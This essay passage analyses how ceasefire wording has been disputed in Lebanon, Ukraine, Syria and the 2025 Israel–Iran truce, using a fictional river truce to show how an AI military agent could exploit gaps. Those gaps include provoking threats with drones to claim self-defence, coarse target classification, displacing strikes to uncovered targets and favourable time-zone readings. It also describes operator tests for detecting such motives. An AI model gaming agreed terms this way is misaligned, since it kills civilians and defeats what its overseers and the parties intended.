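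Netanyahu called the launch "a serious violation". The phrase has legal weight because a serious violation can entitle the other side to end a truce. Israel struck more than 20 targets within hours. Reuters (2024) reported that at least nine people were killed in two southern towns.

Some accounts say the evening strikes killed 11 people. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2024) attributes that figure to Lebanon's health ministry. Reuters' breakdown shows that 11 was the toll for the whole day and that two of those people died in earlier strikes elsewhere in the south. Counting those two deaths among the evening's makes Hezbollah's launch look like the start of the day's violence, though Hezbollah presented it as a reply.

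Israel's military carried out its heaviest strikes since the truce began, then declared that the country "remains obligated" to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Israel Says It’s Still Committed to Ceasefire After New Strikes* (2024). Both sides said after the strikes that they remained committed to the truce.

On the narrow reading, most of this fire was hard to justify as defence. Hezbollah's two projectiles did not stop any attack. Israel's strikes came after the projectiles had landed, so they could not stop them either. Israel's military said it had hit dozens of launchers. On the narrow reading, launchers about to fire would be lawful targets, but those in storage would not. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, Hezbollah cannot invoke Article 51 because it is a non-state group.

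A retaliation loop starts when each side treats the other's defence as an attack. Suppose each act of force leads the other side to commit R further acts on average. R is the chance that the other side counts the act as an attack, multiplied by the number of strikes it sends back. When R is below 1, one first strike leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − R)

acts, including the first. If each side counts half of the other's strikes as attacks and answers each of those with one strike, R is 0.5 and the average total is 2. If each counts nine in ten, the total is 10. If they count nine in ten and send back two strikes for one, R is 1.8 and the exchange can keep growing until somebody changes the rule. A narrow reading of self-defence keeps R low because it rules out answering an attack that is already over.

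The exchange of 2 December didn't escalate like this. As of 11 December, the Lieber Institute analysis still found no full-scale return to hostilities. Jensehaugen and Rustad (2026), in *Does 'ceasefire' still have any real meaning?*, give two reasons why truces can survive heavy violence, both based mainly on Gaza. The side that declares a truce over risks being blamed for restarting the war, and the weaker side has more to lose from full-scale fighting than from a bad truce. Political leaders weigh these considerations, but an AI agent that decides strike by strike would do so only if its instructions or training included them.

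### Counting the violations

L'Orient Today (2025), Shafaq News' *Israel killed 100+ civilians in Lebanon since ceasefire, UN says* (2025) and Reuters' *Israeli strikes have killed at least 127 civilians in Lebanon since ceasefire* (2025) give totals for roughly the first year of the 2024 truce.

| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| UNIFIL | Israeli air and ground violations | More than 10,000 |
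| The newspaper L'Orient-Le Jour | Israeli violations of the truce, to 14 November 2025 | More than 12,000, with 343 people killed |
| Lebanese authorities | Ceasefire violations, to 20 November 2025 | 5,350, with 331 people killed |
| UN human rights office | Civilians killed in Israeli strikes | At least 127 |

The death tolls are close, but the highest count of violations is more than twice the lowest. Much of the gap probably comes from what each counter included. About three-quarters of UNIFIL's violations happened in the air, according to Truthout. A surveillance flight can infringe Resolution 1701 without being an "offensive military operation", so UNIFIL's total does not measure how often Israel broke the promise in paragraph 2. The totals also do not separate strikes on a crew about to fire from strikes on a warehouse, although the competing readings depend on that distinction.

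The later texts have not settled the argument. UNMAS's *Lebanon* reports that UNIFIL observed Israeli forces launching 113 projectiles on 5 August 2026. Prentis (2026), in *Israeli army strikes southern Lebanon in response to alleged ceasefire breach*, reports that Israel's army described that day's strikes as a response to a Hezbollah breach, and that direct talks between the two governments in Rome ended as a result. Lebanese media were still reporting Israeli strikes on 30 November, according to Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026).

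### False alarms at the river

Suppose the commanders of the fictional western army have chosen the narrow reading and told their agent to strike only when an attack is under way or imminent. The agent can't directly observe whether an attack is imminent. It has cameras, radar and a detector, which is a program that estimates whether each truck on the east bank is preparing a rocket attack.

Over the first weeks of the truce, the detector checks 10,000 truck movements. Ten of them are preparations for an attack. The rest carry things like food, furniture and soldiers going on leave. The detector catches 95% of the real preparations and wrongly flags only 2% of the other movements.

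- Correct alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / 209.3, or about 4.5%

An agent that struck on every alarm would destroy about 200 harmless trucks to stop nine or ten attacks. Its operators could truthfully quote the 95% figure without knowing that this would happen.

The truce itself lowers the share of alarms that are real. During the war, perhaps 500 of every 10,000 trucks were carrying rockets to a launch site. The same detector would then have raised 475 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so about 71% of its alarms were real. When the truce begins at midnight, most attacks stop but the harmless traffic continues, so the share falls to 4.5% even though the software hasn't changed. Officers who had good reason to trust the alarms during the fighting would be wrong to keep trusting them during the truce.

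The detector gives each truck a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The operators can make it more cautious by raising the threshold, which reduces both true and false alarms. The figures for the two stricter settings below are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Threshold | Real preparations caught, of 10 | Harmless trucks flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
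|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | about 200 | 4.5% |
| Medium | 6 | about 5 | 55% |
| High | 3 | about 0.5 | 86% |

With the low threshold, striking on every alarm amounts to treating a faint suspicion as an imminent attack. With the high threshold, the agent waits until the evidence is close to conclusive, and seven attacks get through. Clause 2 of the truce is the same in every row, so the person who sets the threshold decides how much of the risk falls on the town and how much on truck drivers across the river. In most organisations, that person would be an engineer tuning for accuracy.

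If the agent sets its own threshold, its choice depends on its objective. In the simple model, an agent weighs the mission's gain against the expected harm from a breach. The low threshold produces about 21 false alarms for each correct one, so the agent would strike on every alarm if it counted a missed attack as more than 21 times as bad as destroying a harmless truck. An agent told to prevent rocket fire on a town, and told nothing about trucks, could easily give a missed attack that much weight.

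A high score also doesn't prove that an attack will come soon. The detector was trained on past examples labelled "preparing an attack". If that label meant that rockets were fired within the hour, the detector picks up something like imminence. If it meant within a month, the detector picks up planned attacks, and the agent will apply the April 2026 wording to a truce that doesn't contain it. Raising the threshold won't fix this, because the detector may give a score of 99% to a rocket that nobody means to fire for three weeks.

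Checking each alarm with a second detector would help. If the second detector were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 69% of the trucks flagged by both would be part of real preparations. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since most cameras can't tell a truck full of drainpipes from a truck full of rockets. The agent could also wait and watch, which would carry little risk with a truck but perhaps a great deal with a raised launcher.

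A strike on a false alarm also changes the detector's later inputs. After losing a truck of furniture and its driver, the eastern army disperses its vehicles and moves launchers under the trees in case more strikes follow. The western detector reads these movements as preparation for an attack. If the eastern army has its own agent with a similar detector, each side's precautions will set off the other's alarms, and both agents will record a defensive reason for every shot.

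### Moving close enough to be threatened

The agent could provoke a threat and then claim self-defence. Clause 1 bans offensive operations but does not mention reconnaissance flights, so the agent could send an armed drone to hover 50 metres from an eastern gun crew. If the crew turned its gun towards the drone, the agent could record this as preparation for a hostile act and destroy the gun. It could defend each step separately, although together they could amount to an attack on the eastern army.

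The Lieber Institute analysis counts a state's "assets" among the things it may defend, along with its people and forces. A drone is an asset, so the right of self-defence could cover killing people to protect one. A commander has a strong reason not to send soldiers forward to draw fire, because some of them may die, but has much less reason to hold back a cheap drone.

Nearness matters in the real truce too. JNS's *IDF* (2026) reports an April 2026 statement in which the Israeli military described several incidents in southern Lebanon. Soldiers south of the Yellow Line had seen people they identified as terrorists crossing it towards them, and the military treated this as an immediate threat. It said that acts of self-defence "are not restricted by the ceasefire". Armed men walking towards soldiers may well be dangerous, but these soldiers were inside Lebanon, and the same walk would have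 threatened nobody if the soldiers had been in Israel. Israel says it keeps them there to stop Hezbollah from rebuilding. The incidents are consistent with that reason, but they would look the same if the troops had gone there to create occasions to fire.

Anyone investigating the river agent from outside would have the same difficulty, because a close flight both gets better pictures and provokes gun crews. The test for intention proposed by Ward and colleagues suggests asking whether the agent would still have flown across if it could have had equally good pictures from the west bank. The western army, unlike the eastern army, can test this by replaying the situation in simulation with a better camera on its own side of the river. If the agent still makes close flights, the pictures were probably not the reason for them.

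The operators could also take away the agent's permission to fire in self-defence and see whether it stops flying close. That result would be harder to interpret, because a cautious agent that wasn't trying to provoke anyone would also keep its distance once it could no longer protect the drone.

The agent may not plan to provoke anyone. Training that rewards completed missions can strengthen a habit of flying close to the far bank, just as it can strengthen loose readings, because those flights lead to more permitted strikes. The agent could then accurately report that it flew there for surveillance, while its strikes kept killing eastern gun crews and it logged them as self-defence.

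## Ceasefires that cover only some places, forces or targets

Clause 1 of the river truce bans offensive operations only "in the river zone", and the two armies never drew the zone on a map. If the agent may strike outside the zone but not inside it, where the zone ends matters as much to its mission as what "offensive" means. Negotiators of real partial ceasefires have set limits by place, armed group and type of target, and people have fought over all three.

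### Places

In February 2015 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Germany and France negotiated for 17 hours in Minsk to reach a truce for eastern Ukraine. Nechepurenko (2015), in *Debaltseve Was Fatal Flaw in Minsk Agreement on Ukraine*, reports that they failed to agree on one key issue, the fighting around Debaltseve, a railway junction where pro-Russian separatists appeared to have encircled thousands of Ukrainian troops. The deal did not mention the town. Its first point, in the UK Parliament's *Package of Measures for the Implementation of the Minsk Agreements* (2015), requires an "immediate and comprehensive ceasefire in certain areas of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions" from midnight on 15 February.

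Firing stopped at midnight across much of the front, according to The Moscow Times (2015), but the separatists kept attacking Debaltseve. DW's *Pro-Russian rebels reject truce at 'encircled' town* (2015) quotes Eduard Basurin, a senior commander, who claimed the town as separatist territory and argued that "internal is internal". Kyiv Post's *Fire ceased everywhere except Debaltseve, separatists say* quotes their political leader, Oleksandr Zakharchenko, as saying that the Minsk agreements "don't say a word about Debaltseve". He ordered the separatists to block any break-out, and they warned that they would treat an attempt to move the trapped troops as aggression, so the Ukrainians could neither stay safely nor leave. The separatists took the town on 18 February, and hundreds of soldiers reportedly died trying to get out.

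Basurin's argument fails whether or not Debaltseve lay inside separatist territory. The Minsk text uses "certain areas" for the districts that the separatists held, and elsewhere calls their forces the armed formations "from certain areas", so the ceasefire applied to Debaltseve if it was in their territory. If it was outside, they were attacking across the line of confrontation, where Basurin accepted that shooting had to stop. The text also requires the separatists to withdraw heavy weapons from the line that the parties had agreed in September 2014, and the Jamestown Foundation (2015) points out that this earlier agreement left Debaltseve on the Ukrainian side.

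Zakharchenko's argument from silence is a little stronger, because the leaders knew about the battle and had no common intention about how it should end. But they still signed a comprehensive ceasefire, which doesn't need to name every town it covers.

A boundary can also move after a truce begins. The October 2025 truce in Gaza put Israeli troops behind the yellow line, which is separate from the one in Lebanon. According to The Week's *The point of an imperfect ceasefire*, Israeli forces have since captured more territory, in violation of the truce. An agent with a map from October would have the wrong boundary. An agent that updated its map to follow its own troops would do worse, because every advance would change who counted as an intruder, and that could include a family that had never left home.

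Rockets can reach the town from 12 km east of the river. If the ceasefire zone is a strip 1 km wide, most launch sites lie outside it and the agent can go on striking them. If the zone includes every place from which a rocket can reach the town, the agent has to stop nearly all its strikes. The narrow zone makes it easier for an agent to carry out an order to prevent rocket fire. Its operators could check for bias by asking whether the eastern army may shell a western depot 2 km from the river. An agent that uses the 1 km strip for its own strikes but calls that shelling a breach is applying a wider zone to the enemy.

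### Forces

The cessation of hostilities that the United States and Russia arranged for Syria in February 2016 covered only some of the armed groups fighting there. The US State Department's *Joint Statement of the United States and the Russian Federation* (2016) excludes Islamic State, al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate the Nusra Front, and any other group the UN Security Council had designated as terrorist. Russia, the Syrian government and the US-led coalition would keep attacking these groups. Other armed groups had until noon on 26 February to tell Washington or Moscow that they accepted the terms.

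The document does not make clear whether the truce covered a rebel group that never replied. The main statement applies the truce to parties that have accepted it, but the annex first applies it to "any party" to the fighting that is not excluded. A later paragraph of the annex requires an end to bombing only for confirmed groups, so the silent group was probably unprotected. A programmer who had copied only the annex's opening sentence would have treated the group as protected.

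In Aleppo, rebels protected by the ceasefire worked alongside Nusra, which was excluded from it. Bonsey (2016), in *Can High-Stakes Diplomacy Save Syria’s Battered Truce?*, explains that these rebels cooperated with Nusra despite deep differences because they faced an enemy with an air force and needed the help. The joint statement assigned a task force to mark out the territory that excluded groups held, but this was impossible where they shared streets with protected groups. Shanahan (2016), in *Syria*, reports that Russia and the Syrian government regarded anyone who worked with Nusra as a legitimate target. The United States and its allies thought the two governments were exaggerating Nusra's area so that they could take more of the city. The Institute for the Study of War's *Syrian Armed Opposition Forces in Aleppo* (2016) had already warned in February that the exclusion would give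 the two governments a pretext for attacking other rebels.

A careless statement by a US military spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, then made the pretext look more credible. When reporters asked about Russian air strikes on Aleppo in April, he said it was "primarily al-Nusra who holds Aleppo". Business Insider's *The Defense Department made a big gaffe that helps Putin and Assad* (2016) objected that the city also contained civilians and rebel groups that had accepted the truce. The State Department corrected Warren the following week, according to EA WorldView, which said Nusra had no fighters in the city. Bonsey's account is that Nusra had some assets there but other rebels dominated. An AI agent that had taken its target data from Warren's briefing would have treated much of a protected city as open to attack until the State Department's correction.

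Relying on labels can also protect fighters whom a ceasefire is meant to exclude. In July 2016 Nusra disavowed al-Qaeda and changed its name. The State Department's spokesman said that Washington's view of the group had not changed, according to Al Arabiya's *Attempt at US Russia cooperation in Syria suffers major setbacks* (2016). Software that checked names against the February list could have started protecting fighters it had targeted under the old name.

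Ten years later, the United States and Iran openly disagreed about whether their truce covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Hezbollah. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, who had mediated, announced on 7 April 2026 that the two countries, "along with their allies", had agreed to a ceasefire "everywhere including Lebanon and elsewhere" (Business Today, 2026). Netanyahu soon said that it did not include Lebanon. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the terms "clear and explicit" and said the United States had to choose between a ceasefire and "continued war via Israel" (Axios, *Vance*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance called the dispute "a legitimate misunderstanding". He said the Iranians thought the truce included Lebanon, "and it just didn't" (Pamuk and Jones, *US did not agree that ceasefire would cover Lebanon, Vance says*, 2026). Trump told PBS that the deal left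 Lebanon out "because of Hezbollah" (OPB, *Ceasefire is threatened as Israel expands Lebanon strikes and Iran closes strait*, 2026).

Vance described a truce that covered Iran and America's allies, including Israel. On that reading, Iran could not attack Israel, but Israel could keep attacking Iran's ally. Sharif's wording protects the allies of both sides. It is harder to tell whether anyone was honestly mistaken. American and Israeli officials told Axios that Trump and Netanyahu had agreed by phone, shortly before the announcement, that the fighting in Lebanon could continue. Axios could not determine whether American negotiators had ever agreed to something else with Iran. If they had not, somebody in Washington knew that the mediator's announcement was wrong when it came out. The White House did not immediately correct it.

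The day after the announcement, 50 Israeli jets attacked about 100 sites in Lebanon, and Lebanese civil defence counted at least 254 dead. Iran threatened to abandon the talks. An agent briefed from Sharif's post would have ruled out those strikes, and one briefed from Netanyahu's statement would have allowed them.

### Targets and activities

Trump and Putin agreed a limited truce for Ukraine by phone on 18 March 2025. The White House account, in The American Presidency Project's *Readout of President Donald J. Trump's Call with President Vladimir Putin* (2025), calls it an "energy and infrastructure ceasefire". The Kremlin's account, which Newsday (2025) printed, describes a 30-day halt to attacks on "energy infrastructure facilities". The White House wording could protect every bridge and railway in the country. Russia Matters' *Readouts of Trump-Putin Call Reaffirm Divergence of US, RF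 Views* (2025) lists this among many differences between the two accounts. Zelensky wanted the truce to cover railways and ports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zelensky agrees to a limited ceasefire* (2025). Three days after the call, the Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia had suspended only its strikes on energy and was still hitting other facilities, as The Kyiv Independent's *Putin's suspension of strikes on Ukraine's energy infrastructure still in effect* reports.

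The Kremlin then published *A list of energy facilities of Russia and Ukraine* (2025), which it said it had agreed with the Americans. Ukraine's energy ministry said Kyiv had agreed a different list with the Americans, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's list of energy facilities banned from attacks differs from Russian version*.

| Target | Kremlin's list | Ukraine's list | "Energy and infrastructure" |
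|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Oil refinery | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Gas well | Not listed | Protected | Protected |
| Coal mine | Not listed | Protected | Protected |
| Factory making energy equipment | Not listed | Protected | Arguable |
| Railway bridge | Not listed | Not listed | Protected |

The most important omission from the Kremlin's list was oil and gas production sites, which the ministry said had recently suffered more Russian attacks than anything else in the sector. The two countries still disagree about what a truce should cover. In November 2026 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia wanted a proposed Black Sea truce to cover oil transport and to stop Ukrainian attacks on the Russian oil sector. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports that Ukraine would accept that only as part of a wider energy truce.

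A truce may also restrict only some activities. In October 2026 a short humanitarian truce let hundreds of stranded people leave Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town in southern Ukraine. Dmytro Lytvyn, an adviser to Zelensky, later said that the Russians "brought in equipment and rotated troops under the cover of a humanitarian operation", according to CNA. Lytvyn made this accusation while objecting to Putin's offer of a similar truce in Kostyantynivka, so it needs independent confirmation.

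Even if the accusation is true, it could refer either to troops moving on an ordinary road during a pause or to soldiers or equipment hidden among evacuation vehicles. Ordinary troop movements are common during pauses, which Chatham House notes let armies reposition and resupply. Hiding soldiers or equipment in an evacuation would abuse the arrangement itself and make the next evacuation more dangerous. Chatham House holds that parties must carry out such agreements in good faith, whatever their format.

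### Displacement, reclassification and silence

Suppose the two armies at the river add an annex to their truce. The annex protects power stations and waterworks on both banks and excludes the Hill Brigade, a militia that fights beside the eastern army and has refused to stop. The agent now has three ways to keep fighting without openly breaking a term.

An AI agent could shift its attacks to whatever the truce doesn't cover. An agent that treats the truce as a limit will do this automatically, because it picks the best action still allowed. Human armies do it too. In 2016, Syrian government forces used a truce to concentrate on Islamic State, which the terms plainly allowed, and retook the city of Palmyra. Russia appears to have done something similar twice with its air campaign. In April 2025, Malenko and Hunder reported for Reuters, Zelensky said that Russia had reduced its strikes on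 energy but was launching as many missiles and drones as before at other civilian infrastructure. During another energy truce in January 2026, Zelensky said there were almost no strikes on energy facilities over one night and day. Ukraine's prime minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, counted at least seven drone attacks on railway facilities in about the same period, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Zelensky says ‘almost’ no Russian strikes on Ukraine’s power grid* (2026).

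Displacement onto a military target that the ceasefire doesn't cover is lawful, and each army should expect it from the other. The law of war still protects civilians and their property outside the truce, so a gap in the terms doesn't make a playground or a hospital a lawful target. Displacement defeats the truce when attacking the new target causes the harm that the protection was meant to prevent. Suppose the annex protects the power station, so the agent bombs the railway that brings its coal, and the electricity still goes out. The eastern army may also move ammunition on that railway, which would give the agent a legitimate reason to bomb it. To check the agent's reason, its operators could rerun the decision in simulation with a year's supply of coal already at the power station. If the agent no longer chooses to bomb the railway, its aim was to cut off the electricity.

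The agent could also classify doubtful cases as uncovered. Much depends on the unit that it classifies. Imagine that the east bank has 1,000 firing positions, of which the Hill Brigade holds 100, scattered at random. An agent that judges each position separately and makes no mistakes will treat 10% of them as open to attack. Now suppose it divides the bank into squares of ten positions and opens any square where the Brigade is present. The chance that a square contains at least one Brigade position is about

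1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so about 65% of the squares lose their protection. With squares of 20 positions, the figure rises to 88%. If the agent opens only those squares where the Brigade holds most of the positions, almost none qualify. In every version the agent knows exactly who holds each position. The exposure comes from the size of the square and the word "present", which an engineer may have chosen for convenience. If the Brigade's positions were clustered together, the squares would expose far fewer of its neighbours, but fighters who need each other's help tend to mix, as they did in Aleppo.

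Armies have to classify targets, and they may change a label when they learn something new. If a regular eastern unit deserts to the Brigade, the agent should report it, and the western commanders may remove the unit's protection. The Syrian terms addressed a related problem by letting ministers, rather than individual pilots, exclude a party that persistently broke the truce. Reclassification defeats the truce when the only reason for it is that the old label prevented a mission. A record of each change, with the evidence for it and the mission it allowed, would help to identify such cases.

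Treating silence as permission is sometimes correct. If a term protects a list of things, that term does not protect anything missing from the list. The Kremlin's list omits gas wells, so that list does not prohibit attacks on them. But if a term bans something generally and then lists exceptions, anything not excepted remains banned, which is why Zakharchenko was wrong about Debaltseve. The Syrian terms combine the two approaches, because to be covered, a group had to be absent from the list of terrorists and probably also had to be on the list of those who had accepted.

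Clause 1 of the river ceasefire is a general ban on offensive operations in the zone, and it mentions neither cyberattacks nor trenches. Disabling the eastern army's radar with a cyberattack before a raid is an offensive operation, so the clause forbids it. Digging a trench on the west bank attacks nobody, so the western army may dig. An agent that reasons from the ban will reject the cyberattack and permit the trench, while one that checks only whether the clause mentions an act will permit both.

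### What a partial truce can still achieve

Partial truces have still saved lives. Bonsey credits the Syrian truce with significantly reducing violence across much of the country and creating enough calm for peaceful protests to resume, including some against Nusra. The Carter Center's *The Cessation of Hostilities* (2016) found that, as of late April, the renewed fighting was still relatively isolated and fewer civilians were fleeing than before the truce. According to OSW, a truce in Ukraine at Easter 2026 failed to stop the fighting on the front line, but both sides refrained from air strikes deep in each other's territory.

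The 2025 energy truce is a weaker example. The Kyiv Independent's *‘There was no ceasefire’* (2025) reports that Ukraine stopped its drone strikes on Russian refineries and fuel depots, and that Russia stopped its massed attacks on large energy facilities. But Ukraine recorded more than 30 Russian attacks on energy infrastructure after 25 March, mostly on types of facility that Russia had agreed to spare. Attacks on those types of facility were breaches regardless of whether the parties thought the truce covered gas wells.

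A truce that covers only some places can reduce civilian deaths even if every strike it prevents there moves elsewhere. Suppose the river agent carried out 100 strikes a week during the war, 60 in the river zone and 40 beyond it. People live along the water, so each strike in the zone killed 0.5 civilians on average, and each strike beyond it killed 0.2. The weekly toll was 30 + 8 = 38. If the truce makes the agent move all 60 strikes out of the zone, the toll falls to 100 × 0.2 = 20, although the number of strikes stays the same. If the uncovered places were the crowded ones, moving the strikes would raise the toll. This could happen if a truce protected power stations and the drones struck railway stations instead. The Kyiv Independent describes deadly Russian attacks on civilians during the energy truce, including one that killed 20 people at a playground in Kryvyi Rih, though nobody can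 show that the truce caused them.

Narrow truces are also easier to get and to keep. Chatham House judges that the more limited the purpose of a pause, the more likely the parties are to respect it. The academics Avishay Ben-Sasson-Gordis and Simon Frankel Pratt, cited in The Week, argue that even failed truces can set a new baseline for later bargaining. Sceptics answer that armies use the time to regroup, as they did in Syria, where Bonsey says the government and its allies prepared their Aleppo offensive during the cessation. He also argues that a truce limited to small parts of the country can't last, because the government could move forces from the quiet fronts to the others.

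If Bonsey is right about why the Syrian truce collapsed, better wording might not have saved it. He argues that powerful forces on both sides wanted to resume fighting, and that better monitoring alone would not have changed that. A government determined to take Aleppo would have found some other reason to bomb it. An AI agent's motive is easier to change, at least when it comes from written instructions. When the western operators added the truce, they left the instruction to "prevent rocket fire" in place, which gave the agent a reason to prefer a narrow zone, a large grid square and a short list of protected targets.

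## When a ceasefire begins and ends

Clause 3 of the river truce sets its start at midnight, but someone might count a strike as a breach from any of five different moments.

Suppose that at 18:00 the two sides agree to a truce, and at 19:00 they announce it. A western drone that took off before midnight hits its target at 00:10. A western patrol with a broken radio learns of the truce at 00:40.

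| Moment | At the river | Why a strike after it might be a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 18:00 | Both sides have promised to stop, so a late attack looks like bad faith |
| Public announcement | 19:00 | People across the river may rely on it and leave their shelters |
| Effective time | 00:00 | The text sets this hour |
| Last weapon's arrival | 00:10 | No weapon launched before midnight is left to explain an explosion |
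| Receipt of the order | 00:40 | The patrol can no longer plead ignorance |

If the patrol fires a mortar at 00:30, the western army has broken the truce, though the soldiers themselves did nothing wrong. The effective time binds the whole army, and the army was responsible for getting the order out.

The drone is a harder case because it launched before midnight and arrived after. Launch time is the fairer test for an artillery shell fired a second before midnight, because no one can control the shell once it is fired. But a drone that circles and picks its target at 00:10 is still carrying out an offensive operation after midnight, which clause 1 forbids.

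### The Israel–Iran truce of June 2025

President Trump announced a truce between Israel and Iran on 23 June 2025, after less than two weeks of war. In a post quoted by the Indian news agency ANI, he promised a "Complete and Total CEASEFIRE" in "approximately 6 hours", when both countries had completed their "in progress, final missions". Silow-Carroll reports in *Trump Announces ‘Complete and Total Ceasefire’ Between Israel and Iran* that the post went out shortly after 6 p.m. Eastern time, which put the start at about midnight in Washington. Trump also wrote that Iran would start the ceasefire, that Israel would start "upon the 12th Hour", and that the war would officially end at the 24th hour.

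The wording could mean that both countries must stop at midnight, or that Israel may continue until noon. "Final missions" is also ambiguous. "In progress" suggests missions already under way at six o'clock, but an agent that wanted to keep fighting could call any mission its final one.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then introduced another deadline. He wrote that there was no agreement yet, but that Iran did not intend to continue if Israel stopped by 4 a.m. Tehran time. The Times of Israel reported that he sent the message at 4:16 a.m., after the deadline had passed. The deadline was 8:30 p.m. in Washington, three and a half hours before Trump's midnight deadline.

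The table compares the times of four attacks with the three clocks. The times come from the Israeli Prime Minister's Office and *Iran Update Special Report, June 24, 2025, Morning Edition* (Parry, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). "Late" means after the attacker's own stopping time.

| Attack | Eastern time | Both stop at 8:30 p.m. | Both stop at midnight | Iran stops at midnight, Israel at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
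| Israeli strike on central Tehran | 8 p.m. | On time | On time | On time |
| Iranian barrage that killed four people in Beersheba | Shortly before midnight | Late | On time | On time |
| First missile that Israel reported after the start | 12:06 a.m. | Late | Late | Late |
| Israeli strike on a radar | About 7:35 a.m. | Late | Late | On time |

Parry and colleagues conclude that Israel appears to have halted its attacks at 8:30 p.m. and Iran at midnight, so each side's halt matches a different start time for the ceasefire. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) likewise found no reports of Israeli strikes in the hours after 4 a.m. in Tehran, while Iranian missiles were heading for Israel nearly an hour after that time. Araghchi had not made a firm commitment, since he described an intention and said the final decision would come later.

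The noon reading is the weakest because neither Israel nor Trump used it, although the post supports it almost word for word. Israel's government said the ceasefire started for both sides at 7 a.m. local time, which was midnight in Washington, and called the radar strike a response to Iranian violations. At about 7 a.m. in Washington, Trump warned Israel that dropping its bombs would be a "MAJOR VIOLATION", according to Michigan Public (2025). An agent that had only the post could have bombed Iran for twelve hours after midnight and cited the text to justify every strike.

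It isn't certain that even the 12:06 missile broke the ceasefire. Good Morning America reports that Iran denied firing anything after the start. Israel's timeline lists the launch at 7:06 local time. If that was the time of impact instead, the missile left Iran before the truce began, because the flight takes longer than six minutes. The start time is also too imprecise to settle a dispute about six minutes, since it was set at "approximately 6 hours" from a post sent "shortly after" six.

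### Whose midnight

The State Department text of the April 2026 Israel–Lebanon truce, which Jewish Virtual Library reproduces, gives a precise but probably wrong start time of "17:00 EST" on 16 April. Washington was then on daylight time, an hour ahead of Eastern Standard Time (EST). If the stated time is read literally, the truce began at 1 a.m. in Beirut and Jerusalem. If "EST" just meant Washington time, it began at midnight.

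News organisations published both conversions. Reuters gave 2100 GMT, which is midnight in Beirut, and Global Village Space gave 22:00. People near the border evidently expected the truce to start at midnight. PBS reports that Hezbollah fired rockets up to its start and that sirens sounded less than ten minutes before midnight.

Many computer programs treat EST as five hours behind GMT all year. An agent that used one to convert the time would make an honest mistake and think it could fight for an extra hour, while an agent that knew everybody meant midnight could use the same conversion as an excuse.

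The November 2024 truce between Israel and Lebanon began "at 4am", with no time zone in the clause, according to the Peace Agreements Database's *Announcement of a Cessation of Hostilities and Related Commitments* (2024). Omitting the time zone was less risky here because Beirut and Jerusalem kept the same time that day, and few people would have assumed the mediators' time in Paris or Washington.

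The river truce has the same gap, and it matters more if the two banks keep different time. Suppose eastern clocks are an hour ahead. From 23:00 to midnight western time, the eastern army may think the truce has begun while the western army does not. An agent could stop striking at the earlier midnight and wait until the later one before accusing the eastern army of a breach. The mission would lose an hour of offensive strikes, but the agent could still defend the town. The agent would be using a different clock for each side if it kept striking until western midnight but reported an eastern rocket at 23:30 western time as a violation.

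### Fighting before the deadline

Paragraph 12 of the 1953 Korean Armistice, in the text that United States Forces Korea publishes, requires the commanders to "order and enforce" a complete cessation of hostilities, effective twelve hours after signing. The delay gave the order time to reach the front, and the wording made the commanders responsible for getting it there.

The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the two chief delegates finished signing at 10:12 a.m. on 27 July. Artillery fire, air attacks and naval shelling continued all day without breaking the armistice. The fighting stopped at 10 p.m.

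The armies stopped at 10 p.m. because both sides understood that the ceasefire began then. A very literal reader could still have argued for a later start. Twelve hours after 10:12 a.m. is 10:12 p.m., and General Mark Clark, the UN commander, countersigned that afternoon, so counting from the last signature would have delayed the ceasefire until the next morning.

The delay was shorter in 1918, when Germany and the Allies signed their armistice shortly after 5 a.m. on 11 November and it took effect at 11 a.m. Some Allied commanders kept attacking through the morning, and men died fighting for land that the terms already obliged Germany to give up within about two weeks.

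A known deadline can make it worthwhile to bring attacks forward. Before the ceasefire takes effect, an agent expects no penalty for a breach, and it may be unable to strike any remaining targets afterwards. Suppose it has 24 launchers to strike and normally strikes one an hour, but can strike four. If the ceasefire begins immediately, it strikes none. With six hours' notice, it can strike all 24, as many as it would normally strike in a day. A shorter delay would leave less time for these attacks, but more units would not receive the order in time.

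Israel and Iran both launched heavy attacks in the last hours before the June 2025 truce. Israel National News' *The missile that violated the ceasefire* counted six Iranian barrages, with about 20 missiles, in the final two hours, while Parry and colleagues list five attacks over a longer period. Israel's military said it had dropped more than 100 munitions on Tehran overnight. The two countries had already been bombing each other heavily for days, so these figures don't show how much the deadline increased the attacks.

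Some language models fight differently when time is short. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, median peak escalation for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 175 in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one. Claude Sonnet 4's stayed around 850 in both. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The deadlines also decided who won, which a truce usually doesn't.

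An agent may also miss the start because it misjudges how long its own work takes. A language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from what it reads. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for set periods. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. On the shortest requests, Fable usually ran over, taking a median of 1.8 times the requested period. At that rate, a ten-minute task that began at 23:50 would end at 00:08. The agents could have checked a clock, so access to the time isn't enough by itself. Telling a model how much time is left often helps. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents working against a real clock often did much better when they were told the remaining time,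 and they almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns instead.

### How a truce ends

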